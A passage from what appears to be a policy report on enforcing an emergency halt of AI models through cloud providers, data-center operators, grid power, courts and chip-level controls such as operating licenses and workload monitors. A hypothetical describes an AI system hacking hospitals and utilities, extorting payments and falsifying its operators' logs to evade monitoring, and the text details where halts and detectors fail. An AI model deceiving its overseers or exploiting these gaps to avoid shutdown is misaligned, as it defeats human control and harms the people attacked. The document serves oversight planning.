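| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Cloud providers |
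| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta, its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true number could be between 1 million and 2.5 million. The number of owners is less uncertain. The five largest owners, together with CoreWeave and SpaceX, probably hold most of the machines these developers use. An order to stop frontier training in the United States might therefore need to name only those seven companies and perhaps a few smaller owners.

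An order to stop everyone from running a particular model would have to reach many more machines. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* observes that a lot of AI computing power goes to users other than the frontier labs. Cloud providers could not tell which of those users had a copy of the model.

### When the landlord is the developer

Google, Meta and SpaceX own the machines their AI laboratories depend on. If Google's leadership refused to halt a Gemini model, the government could hardly overcome that refusal by turning to Google's cloud division, which the same leadership controls. For this reason, Heim and colleagues wanted their rules to cover a company's internal use of its own machines, but that only puts a second legal duty on the same company. The government would have to compel Google directly or go to whoever supplies the buildings and power.

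More developers may come to own the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Anthropic was planning to buy a large number of Google's AI chips in 2026, and OpenAI reportedly also wants to own more hardware. Each purchase makes it harder for officials to enforce a halt through cloud providers when a developer refuses to comply.

Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud provider with a financial stake in a developer has an unusually strong incentive to help it mislead regulators, since both profit from rapid progress. They suggest outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 showed that this incentive isn't always decisive.

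A provider may also have a commercial motive to halt a model. Google and SpaceX rent computing power to Anthropic while developing models that compete with Claude, so they could gain customers if Claude went offline. This is a good reason to let providers carry out halts but not start them on their own.

### Customers who leave, and contracts that bind

A customer suspended by one cloud provider can try another. Switching is easy for someone who needs eight chips but very hard for Anthropic, which was using the equivalent of more than a million. Few companies could offer that much spare capacity at short notice, and engineers would have to adapt the software to different chips. A halt enforced through cloud providers is therefore most reliable against large training runs and mass-market services. To stop a smaller customer, an order would have to go to all the main providers at once and forbid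 them from accepting that customer.

Some contracts limit a provider's freedom to cut off a customer. When Israel awarded its government cloud project, Nimbus, to Amazon and Google in 2021, Israeli officials said the terms barred both companies from shutting down services or denying them to particular government bodies. If the intelligence unit did move to Amazon under those terms, Amazon would have less freedom to cut it off than Microsoft had.

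Ordinary cloud contracts usually let a provider suspend a customer when the customer breaks the contract's terms or when the law requires it. But an official's phone call is not a legal requirement, and a provider that acts on one may have to pay damages if the alarm turns out to be false, so its lawyers will want a written order first. Congress could remove much of this delay by protecting providers from breach-of-contract claims when they obey a halt order in good faith.

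### Hospitals and utilities

Nayara had to scale back its 400,000-barrel-a-day refinery that summer because it was short of fuel storage and ships after the sanctions, not because it lost Microsoft's software, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). A refinery can run for a few days without its usual email, but a hospital that uses an AI model to prioritize scans, or a utility that uses one to predict demand, might have more trouble without it.

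A cloud provider that sells access to an AI model can limit the harm a halt does to hospitals and other critical users because they are its own customers. It can warn them, move them to an older model or, if the order allows, cut them off last. A provider that only rents computing power to the developer doesn't know who the developer's customers are. If it suspends the developer's whole account, a hospital may learn of the halt only when its software stops working. Officials who have to rely on this second kind of provider should therefore get a list of critical users from the developer before an emergency, since a developer defying an order is unlikely to hand one over.

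## Data-center operators and the power supply

If the developer and its cloud provider both refuse to carry out a halt, the data-center operator can still switch off the servers, network companies can cut their connections, and the utility can cut the grid supply. Colgan and colleagues list cutting the grid supply as the last in a series of escalating responses, and conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this quickly. They identify five reasons an order to cut power could fail, including difficulty finding the machines, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainty. Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route if the companies won't act voluntarily, and the grid "at best a weak backstop".

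In a civilizational emergency, officials might quickly disregard the law. A less extreme example is a mid-sized firm that runs a modified model in a colocation center. Over several weeks, the model breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The machines can be located, but no developer can shut down the software.

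The times below are rough estimates and start when a valid order arrives.

| Step | Who holds the switch | What could compel them | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the servers | Data-center operator | Court order or search warrant | Minutes to hours |
| Cut the network | Operator, or every carrier serving the tenant | Court order; a wartime presidential power | Minutes with the operator's help, otherwise hours to days |
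| Cut grid power | Utility or grid operator | Court order; federal emergency order in a few cases | Minutes to cut the supply, but possibly days before the machines stop |

### Switching off the servers

An operator can stop a server without a password by cutting its power. In a colocation center, each rack usually has two separate power feeds, and staff can switch off both. This takes minutes if they know which racks to choose, and the neighboring tenants' servers keep running. Staff can also lock the tenant's cage so that nobody removes the drives, which keeps the model weights on site for investigators.

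A data-center operator knows which racks a tenant rents, but usually not what the tenant runs on them. If the tenant is a cloud provider with thousands of customers, the operator can't tell which servers hold the model. It would have to shut down the whole hall or ask the cloud provider.

Many operators would probably help an official who phoned with a credible warning. But their contracts promise tenants almost uninterrupted power, so operators will want a written order first, as cloud providers will. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would not provide one, because it doesn't cover data-center landlords. The shutdown clause that Britain rejected would have covered data-center operators directly.

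### Cutting the network

In a colocation building, a tenant's cables typically run to a shared room that houses the carriers' equipment. A cooperative operator can unplug those cables in minutes. Without the operator's help, officials would have to reach every carrier, internet exchange and private link that serves the tenant.

The available legal powers are poorly suited to an AI halt. Section 706 of the Communications Act, for example, lets the president close facilities for wire communication, but only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war involving the United States. Congress wrote it with telephone and telegraph companies in mind.

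Unlike a power cut, disconnection lets investigators examine the servers' working memory. Gruetzemacher would accept a system that survives in isolation, provided it can't operate freely and people remove the threat before reconnecting it. But disconnection does little to stop a training run if the chips and the data are in the same building, because the run can continue without the internet.

### Cutting grid power

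Colgan and colleagues count backup power as a failure mode because it kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Several incidents in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, illustrate the problem.

On July 22, 2026, part of a high-voltage line there came loose. Protective equipment isolated the fault within three AC cycles, about a twentieth of a second. According to the timeline in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts dropped off the grid 24 seconds after the line opened. The loss of demand raised the voltage, and about a minute later data centers drawing another 1,099 megawatts dropped off. PJM, which operates the grid in 13 states and Washington, puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two waves. It was the largest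 event of its kind in PJM's history.

These sites' own equipment detected abnormal voltage and switched them to backup power; the utility had not cut them off. They returned to the grid within 30 minutes. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects mandatory rules soon that would make data centers stay connected through small disturbances. Such rules would protect the grid, but they would not stop a site from switching to its generators when a utility disconnects it.

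When grid power fails, batteries carry the load first, typically for five to fifteen minutes. Diesel generators usually start in less than a minute, and operators commonly store enough fuel for a day or two and arrange deliveries of more. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* cites the state environmental agency as saying that data centers ran on backup power for several days after a fire at a substation in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025.

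Fuel is a weakness at a large site. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.07 gallons for each kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site running entirely on diesel would need this much in a day:

100,000 kilowatts × 24 hours × 0.07 gallons ≈ 168,000 gallons

That is about 20 tanker trucks. Police at the gate could turn them back, and the site would stop once its tanks were empty. At that rate, a single eight-chip server drawing 10 kilowatts needs only about 17 gallons a day.

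Some data centers have their own power plants. Elon Musk's AI company used on-site gas turbines to start up Colossus, the Memphis data center where it trains its Grok models. At full capacity, Colossus would use as much electricity in a year as 200,000 American homes, according to a magazine report in the AI Incident Database. That is an average of roughly 240 megawatts. *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) describes plans for an even larger complex with four nuclear reactors and three gas plants.

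Cutting the grid connection would not stop a site that can run entirely on its own power plant. Officials would have to order the plant's operator to shut it down or, if the plant burns gas, order the pipeline company to close a valve. Cutting off fuel deliveries would not quickly stop a reactor, which usually runs for 18 to 24 months between refuelings.

### What the Federal Power Act allows

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy act in an emergency "with or without notice, hearing, or report". That speed would suit an interim halt, but the powers in the section are for supplying electricity. The Secretary can require temporary connections and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy", and the section doesn't mention disconnecting a customer. Its examples of an emergency also concern electricity, such as a sudden rise in demand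 or a shortage of power plants, although the list ends with "other causes".

The Energy Department has used this authority on data centers repeatedly and quickly in 2026. PJM requested one order on May 17 and got it the next day, according to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). The department issued another on September 1, the same day PJM applied.

None of these orders was meant to stop any computing. In July, the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) let PJM make data centers run their backup generators as a last resort before it cut off other customers. The order exempted generators that serve hospitals, 911 centers, water treatment plants and similar facilities. E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* quotes PJM's request to make data centers rely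 on their own generators, which news reports sometimes call "curtailing" them. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reported a similar order in October. The department has therefore been using section 202(c) to make data centers run on backup generators, which would also let them keep computing if their grid power were cut to enforce a halt.

A determined Secretary might still try to stretch the section. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the department used it in May 2025, a week before an old Michigan coal plant was due to retire, to keep the plant open. State and federal regulators had already decided the plant was unnecessary. The utility obeyed and lost more than $100 million, and the dispute is now in litigation. By comparison, it would not be outlandish to argue that a power over "delivery" includes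 refusing to deliver to one building. The argument would be strongest if an AI system were attacking utilities, because the emergency would then concern the electricity supply. It would be very weak if a model had only deceived its testers.

Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, is better suited to a cyberattack. If the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the Secretary can order measures to protect or restore critical parts of the grid for up to 15 days at a time. The orders can go to the owners, operators and users of that infrastructure, so the Secretary could probably make a utility disconnect a building that was the source of an attack. However, the attack has to threaten the grid, so an AI system that only stole from banks would not qualify. The definition also requires a "malicious act", and lawyers could dispute whether software can commit one when no human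 intended it.

### State utility law

The federal government generally has no jurisdiction over local distribution, the lower-voltage lines that serve most customers, so states make much of the law on disconnection. A state typically requires its utilities to serve everyone in their territory. It lets them disconnect a customer, often after notice, for reasons such as unpaid bills, tampering or an electrical hazard, but the usual reasons don't include running a dangerous AI model.

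Texas comes closest to having a targeted way to cut power to data centers. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets the utility cut their demand when a power shortage forces it to cut off customers. The equipment would work just as well in an AI emergency, but the law doesn't authorize anyone to use it for that.

The treatment of data centers is unsettled even in ordinary shortages. In July, PJM's board proposed plans for curtailing them (Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*). In October, federal regulators rejected a plan to give data centers more responsibility during grid shortages (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*).

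Officials may at least find it easier to locate the biggest sites. Wharton explains that draft rules from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, would register the owner and operator of every computing site of 50 megawatts or more with a high-voltage connection. Officials would then know whom to send an emergency order to, and where. However, the draft doesn't mention tenants, and a utility may see a whole colocation building as one customer. Officials couldn't tell from the registry or the electricity meter which rack held a dangerous system.

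### Why the courts are the more realistic route

A judge can order a named operator to cut power to particular racks. An operator that obeys has a good defense if a tenant sues over the lost power. When investigators have evidence of a crime, a federal judge can also issue a search warrant for the servers, by phone if necessary.

Courts can also make third parties help, under the All Writs Act of 1789. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make the New York Telephone Company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialed. The court noted that the company was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public. A judge could apply the same reasoning to an electric utility or a network carrier.

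The Justice Department used a similar approach in April 2011 against Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers that stole banking passwords. It sued the unidentified operators, seized the servers that controlled the network, and obtained a restraining order that let the government send the infected computers a command to stop the program. Officials didn't have to find the operators first, which would be useful against an AI system with no human behind its actions.

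But Coreflood's operators were committing fraud, and the AI system in the Brown example breaks into computers and extracts money. As with any injunction, a judge would need a violation of this kind in order to act.

A judge may sign an order within hours, but investigators first have to gather evidence, swear to it and identify the right machines. In the example, they would be doing this while the system falsified the firm's logs, and finishing in a day or two would be fast.

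Colgan and colleagues criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Some of the delay in carrying out a halt is avoidable. The Energy Department could answer PJM within a day partly because the Secretary had written about emergency use of backup generators in January, months before the summer heat. The Justice Department could draft model court papers in advance and keep a 24-hour contact at each large operator.

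### What a training run loses

When the power fails, the chips lose whatever is in their working memory. The last saved copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, survives on the storage drives, and engineers can later resume from it. If the software saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a power cut destroys at most 30 minutes of work, and 15 on average. Beam's pre-training took 21.9 days, and 15 minutes is about 0.05% of that. If batteries keep the chips running for a few minutes, the software may have time to save a final checkpoint and lose almost nothing.

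Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, or about one every three hours. A complete loss of power is worse than a single broken chip, because engineers have to restart the cooling, the network and thousands of servers, some of which may fail when the electricity returns. Recovery could take hours or days, but the outage would not ruin the training run.

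This makes a power cut a tolerable response to an alarm that might be false. It also means the run stops only while the power is off, and someone could copy the checkpoint to another site in the meantime.

### Damage to other tenants

In a shared building, the target and its neighbors usually have the same kind of backup power. If the utility cuts the grid supply, the generators start and at first nobody loses power, including the target. To stop the target, officials would have to shut down the generators too, which would also cut off the other tenants, possibly including a bank's payment system or a hospital's records. Switching off individual racks avoids this, so cutting a shared building's power makes sense only when the operator has refused to act and officials can't get into the building.

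Disconnecting a substation could affect many buildings. Loudoun County's main cluster of data centers can draw about 4,250 megawatts. Dominion, the local utility, says that this cluster and a neighboring one handle 70 percent of the world's internet traffic, a widely repeated figure that is probably too high. A sudden disconnection can also disturb other customers, as it did on July 22, when the loss of the first sites caused a second group to disconnect. But PJM, the grid operator, reported no significant effect on reliability, even though demand fell by 3,800 megawatts. A utility could probably disconnect one large site safely, especially with a few minutes' warning.

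Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorize a drastic shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. The operator of a shared data center could keep a current list of tenants that provide critical services and test whether those services can move elsewhere.

### Sites too large to move

The best argument for enforcing a halt through the power supply is that a large data center can't move. A developer can copy its model weights in hours, but a data center that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, transformers, cooling and usually a substation, which take years to assemble. The utility knows where the site is because the owner had to negotiate a connection.

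A government could use that negotiation to prepare for a halt. It could make a large grid connection conditional on the owner agreeing to shut down the data center, including its generators, when lawfully ordered to. Power companies can already ask what a customer's computers are for. Hydro-Québec, for example, charges cryptocurrency miners a separate rate.

This argument is convincing for frontier training, which needs a lot of power at a few sites for weeks. Diesel generators can't replace the grid there for long without frequent truck deliveries that would be easy to see, and few developers could quickly find another site of that size. The argument also holds fairly well for a service with millions of users, since most of its capacity is probably in large data centers. It is much weaker for a site with its own power plant, unless the order covers the plant.

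Controlling the power supply is a poor way to stop a single copy of a model. An eight-chip server draws roughly as much power as a home car charger, which a utility could not distinguish from a building's ordinary demand. Stopping such a copy would require a control in the chips or someone at the server.

Colgan and colleagues studied the sites where models are in use, many of which are small or shared, so their pessimism may not apply to the largest training sites. Cutting the power at those sites could be a serious backstop, but only if Congress gave someone the authority to order the cut and to keep the backup generators off.

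## Chip-level controls and monitoring devices

A control built into a chip would move with the chip, so in principle it could work even on machines that no developer, operator or utility will stop.

Chip-level controls do three jobs. Location reporting shows roughly where a chip is. An operating license makes a chip stop unless an outside authority keeps renewing its permission to run. Workload controls limit what a chip can compute or let an inspector check what it has been computing.

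When the Center for a New American Security proposed an operating license in 2024, it said versions of the technology already existed but needed hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, according to Axios. It also said countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all those chips carried the mechanism. The most visible work since then has been on location and workload checks, which worry chip buyers less.

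In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated how ready these and related measures were. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, "Medium" means real-world use needs significant effort, and "Low" means the measure has no working prototypes.

| Measure | Readiness, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Location reporting built into chips | Low |
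| Monitoring or limits built into chips | Low |
| Verifying that new chips contain the required controls | Low |
| Chips that can only run models, not train them | Medium |
| Monitoring or restriction at the data center | High |

The last rating was generous from the start because it combines switching chips off, which is easy, with classifying their workloads from outside, which engineers are still learning to do.

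### Location reporting

The best-developed method for checking a chip's location is to time a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip proves its identity in the reply, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Because nothing travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far the chip can be from the server.

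Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia and the landmark server is in Kuala Lumpur. Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the greatest possible distance is:

5 milliseconds × 300 kilometers ÷ 2 = 750 kilometers

Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers away, so the chip can't be there. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because a busy network can also cause a delay. The method can confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can't locate a missing one. It also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. GPS would be a poor substitute because its signals are too weak to get through data-center walls and are easy to fake.

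Some chip-level monitoring is already in commercial use. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* notes that Alphabet reportedly uses something similar for its own AI chips. In both cases, the owner monitors its own chips. Checks by outsiders have not gone beyond a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips.

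Cost is not a serious obstacle. Researchers at IAPS estimate that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The "Low" rating is therefore out of date. "Medium" seems about right, because nobody has run the method across millions of chips, some of them owned by people who would want it to fail.

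Location reporting can't stop a chip from running, and it is too imprecise to lead an inspector to a specific building. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill of the same name, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. A circle with that radius covers roughly 7,900 square miles, and one centered on Loudoun County would include all of Northern Virginia's data centers. Officials would still need sales records to find the right one.

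It would be more useful before an emergency, for working out which government to call. The same group estimates that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. That is enough for more than twenty clusters the size of the one that pre-trained Beam, and none of the chips are on any official list.

### Operating licenses

An operating license is a short digital message that allows a chip to run until an expiry date, unlike an export license, which permits a sale. The issuer, perhaps a regulator or the chipmaker, signs the message, which contains the chip's identity and the expiry date. The chip checks the signature and runs until that date. If no new message arrives by then, it stops or slows down.

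Officials could stop a chip just by not renewing its license, without finding it or sending it a command. This would work even if the chip were in an unknown building or its owner had disconnected it from the internet. No other party in the chain can stop a chip in those cases. However, letting the license lapse would stop everything on the chip, including work unrelated to the halted model.

Weaker versions are on the market. Nvidia's software for sharing a chip among virtual machines reduces performance if it can't get a license from a server. Intel has sold server processors with features that stay off until the customer pays for them. These products enforce a sales contract against customers who mostly intend to honor it. As far as is publicly known, nobody sells an AI chip that needs a regulator's permission to run, so for this purpose the license is still a proposal and the "Low" rating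 stands.

A license is also slow. If it lasts T days and an order arrives at a random point in that period, the time remaining is anywhere from zero to T days, and the average delay is T/2. With a 30-day license:

30 days ÷ 2 = 15 days

If the eighteen-day June halt had depended on 30-day licenses, the average chip would have kept running for fifteen of those days.

Even an average delay of T/2 is optimistic, because it assumes that owners renew at the last moment. A careful owner would renew early in case something went wrong. If chips renew when r days remain, the time left varies between r and T, and the average becomes (T + r)/2. Renewing a 30-day license ten days early raises the average from 15 days to 20.

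A training run could finish in that time. Suppose all the chips in Beam's 21.9-day pre-training had 30-day licenses that expired together, with no early renewal, and the order came on the first day. The run would finish if more than 21.9 days remained on the licenses:

(30 − 21.9) ÷ 30 ≈ 27 percent

A one-day license would cut the average delay to twelve hours. But if the issuer's servers failed for more than a day, every licensed chip would stop, including those in hospitals. Sites that keep their machines off the internet would also need someone to deliver a new license every day. A license of about a week might be a tolerable compromise, but waiting for it to expire would still be much slower than phoning a cooperative developer, so licenses make most sense as a backstop for chips whose owners refuse to stop.

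### How long until enough chips carry the control

Suppose every new AI chip carries a license check and no old chip does. If the world's total AI computing power doubles every d months, then after t months it is 2^(t/d) times its original size. The old chips are still there, so they make up 2^(−t/d) of the total, and the controlled share is:

1 − 2^(−t/d)

With a doubling time of 10 months, the share after two years is 1 − 2^(−2.4), or 81 percent. Growth may well be faster than that. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast of a tenfold increase in two years, which implies a doubling time of about 7.2 months:

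1 − 2^(−24/7.2) ≈ 90 percent

At the faster pace, the share would reach 44 percent after six months and 68 percent after a year. These figures don't account for retirements, and they depend on every chipmaker taking part, including Chinese ones.

Controlled chips could make up 90 percent of the total about two years after the first one ships, if growth keeps its pace. But Transformer reports that major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years. If Congress required a built-in license in early 2027, the first such chips might arrive in 2029 and reach 90 percent in 2031. Engineers could add a control through firmware much sooner, and it could also cover chips already in use if their owners installed it.

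The percentage makes the control look stronger than it is. The uncontrolled share shrinks only because the total grows, and the old chips can still do as much as before. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers were together using about 6.1 million H100 equivalents in December 2025. None of those chips were subject to such a license. Chips wear out eventually, but a license on new ones would give owners a reason to keep the old ones running. A control that exists only in new chips can limit training runs much larger than today's, but it can't prevent someone from repeating today's runs on old hardware.

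### Checking the work

AI chips already on sale can perform remote attestation, which means sending a signed description of their configuration and state. Cloud providers use this to assure customers that nobody has altered the system, but it doesn't show whether a chip is training a model or running one.

Nvidia has also sold chips that restrict a particular kind of work. In 2021 it released a graphics card that detected Ethereum mining, a computation that earned people cryptocurrency at the time, and roughly halved its speed, to keep the cards available for gamers. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the limit, and by the middle of 2022 outsiders had defeated it on most of the affected cards. Miners could earn perhaps a few dollars a day from each card, whereas a developer trying to finish a frontier model would have far more money and motive to defeat a restriction.

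Much of the newer work puts the monitor outside the chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, placed a coil around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, trained models or ran inference. Kimpson then fitted a detector only on the permitted activities, idling and inference. The detector needed no examples of forbidden training because it flags anything that doesn't resemble what the operator declared.

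The prototype flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of recording that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes in which he mixed training with declared inference, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of honest work.

One false alarm sounds excellent, but a large site has thousands of chips. If each of the 6,144 chips that pre-trained Beam had its own detector with the same error rate, the site would produce:

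6,144 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 700 false alarms an hour

A single alarm is weak evidence for a rate. A real system would probably ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips changing at once, but Kimpson tested a different system. The detector also depends on the operator making the first recording honestly. If the operator trains a model during that recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and then miss later training without any warning. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording.

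Outside sensors have a big practical advantage over chip-level controls because inspectors can attach them to existing chips instead of waiting for new chips to replace the old ones. However, inspectors need access to the building to do this.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular answer. The developer first commits to a model, and anyone can then check each proof against that commitment. During a halt, a company could use these proofs to show that its answers came from an older, approved model. But the proofs cover only the answers the company chooses to prove, and other chips on the site could be used for anything, so an inspector would also have to account for every chip there.

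Specialists are pursuing several approaches. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a recap from the safety organization FAR.AI, describes a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that also covered recomputation, in which a checker repeats a sample of the declared work and compares results. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published by TIME in August, reports on a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) lists recent work by Amodo, an organization in the field, among the technical advances.

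Lui writes that inspectors can check either that a site only runs permitted models or that its training stays within agreed limits. The second check is harder but would let some training continue, and she warns against putting nearly all the effort into the first. For an interim halt, though, the first is the natural place to begin, because a temporary order can forbid training until the investigation ends.

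None of these tools is ready for that job yet. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that an agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The tools would let the data centers turn back on. That seems right, and it suggests that workload checks matter more later in a halt than at its start. Officials can quickly shut everything down, then use the checks to let ordinary services resume while training stays off.

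#### Chips that can only run approved models

A more radical idea is to stop making chips that can train models. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, summarizes a plan from a team of 26 researchers for a "hardwired" pause. Manufacturers would switch to chips that can only run approved models, and governments would replace the existing ones. Krueger is campaigning for an indefinite moratorium.

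The approved list would also be very useful for a short halt. If officials could remove one model from it, every such chip would no longer run that model but would still run the others. This would work even on a private server in a small company's office, and it would be more precise than a license or a power cut. It would involve the same delay as a license, since each chip would need to receive the new list. Nobody makes these chips today, and they would take years to replace the current stock.

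Krueger says the team's analysis suggests that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. The remainder could still matter. One tenth of a percent of the 6.1 million H100 equivalents that five developers were using last December is about 6,100, close to the number of chips used to pre-train Beam. To be used that way, the hidden chips would have to be brought together in one place, and a cluster of that size is hard to conceal.

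### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which covers the first of the three functions and is meant to catch smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced it in the House. Reuters reported that year that Representative Bill Foster also wanted regulators to prevent chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. That would have been close to an operating license, but the bill doesn't require it.

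The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to the legislative record in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the indictment gave the bill new urgency.

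Its supporters have since tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that a package of amendments to the Senate's version would include it. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The chip provisions were still under negotiation in mid-November, when Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to leave them out for the sake of the chip industry in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*. The final text was due in December, and the act is not yet law.

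Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it will do little for a halt. The House Rules Committee's version, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), applies to chips that companies export or that change hands abroad, so it wouldn't cover a data center in Virginia. It also doesn't require electronic tracking. It lists on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, signal-based checks, and other methods the Commerce Secretary may choose.

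*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal background, makes two sensible criticisms. The bill calls for "periodic" inspections, when surprise inspections would be much harder to prepare for. It also gives Commerce a year after enactment to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill, so the first mandatory checks might not begin until late 2027.

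### Is a built-in switch a security hole?

Nvidia has summed up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company argues that a switch that lets an outsider disable a chip is a built-in weakness, because hackers and hostile governments will look for a way to use it. It also worries about sales. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors.

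The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the act does not require this. Location software would measure a signal's travel time and could not slow the chip, read its data or identify the model it was training. The chip's owner would control the software, and the company responsible would notify the government only if it had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The group rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages, arguing that location checks need no new hardware and expose no content.

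It overstates one point when it says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes only prevents the act from being read as requiring mechanisms that "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, so a manufacturer could still add a kill switch voluntarily.

Supporters of the tracking requirements have the stronger argument on feasibility. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster has since said that Nvidia representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But the company had already called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

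These replies work for location reporting because it can't stop a chip. They don't work for an operating license, which is a kill switch that triggers unless the license is renewed, so Nvidia's objection applies in full. A thief who stole the issuer's signing key could license any chip indefinitely and make a halt meaningless. An attacker who blocked renewals could shut down chips that hospitals and banks depend on.

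A long license period reduces the second danger. If chips renew their 30-day licenses ten days early, an attacker would have to keep the issuer offline for ten days before the first chip stopped, and engineers could probably repair the system by then. The same margin also delays a lawful halt. Several institutions could share control of the signing key, so that no single theft or bribe would be enough to misuse it. This would slow down issuing a license but not refusing one.

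China's suspicion is harder to resolve through engineering. A company in China, Germany or India that bought licensed chips would have to trust Washington to keep renewing the licenses during trade disputes. Transformer notes that even location tracking might push foreign buyers toward Huawei, whose chips remain far behind in quality and scale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that tracking would let the United States sell more chips abroad, since officials who can't detect smuggling have to block sales to whole regions. That is plausible for location tracking, but it seems much less likely that buyers would welcome a chip the US government could switch off, unless their own governments had a say in the decision.

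## Published weights and the limits of an order

After a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can still order the developer to close its hosted version, delete the files from its pages and release no more updates. The developer could do this within hours. But neither it nor any other single company can stop people from running copies they have already downloaded, because those copies are on machines with many owners.

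In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had to write to only one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, an order with the same effect would have had to reach everyone with a copy, and officials would not have known who most of those people were. Congress could ban everyone in the country from running a particular model, but police would have to enforce that law one machine at a time, and it would do little about copies abroad.

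People who download an open-weight model usually also have a legal right to keep it. Many developers use standard open-source licenses such as Apache 2.0, which grants copyright permission that can't be revoked. A developer that obeys a halt order therefore can't withdraw the permission it has already given. The EU's power to order a recall is also limited, because the provider can't disable downloaded copies.

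### Release, leak and theft

A deliberate release leaves officials the least time to act. The developer announces the date, arranges for a hosting site to handle the traffic, and often helps other companies get their software ready to run the model on the first day. Thousands of people may have the weights before anyone outside the company has tested the model properly.

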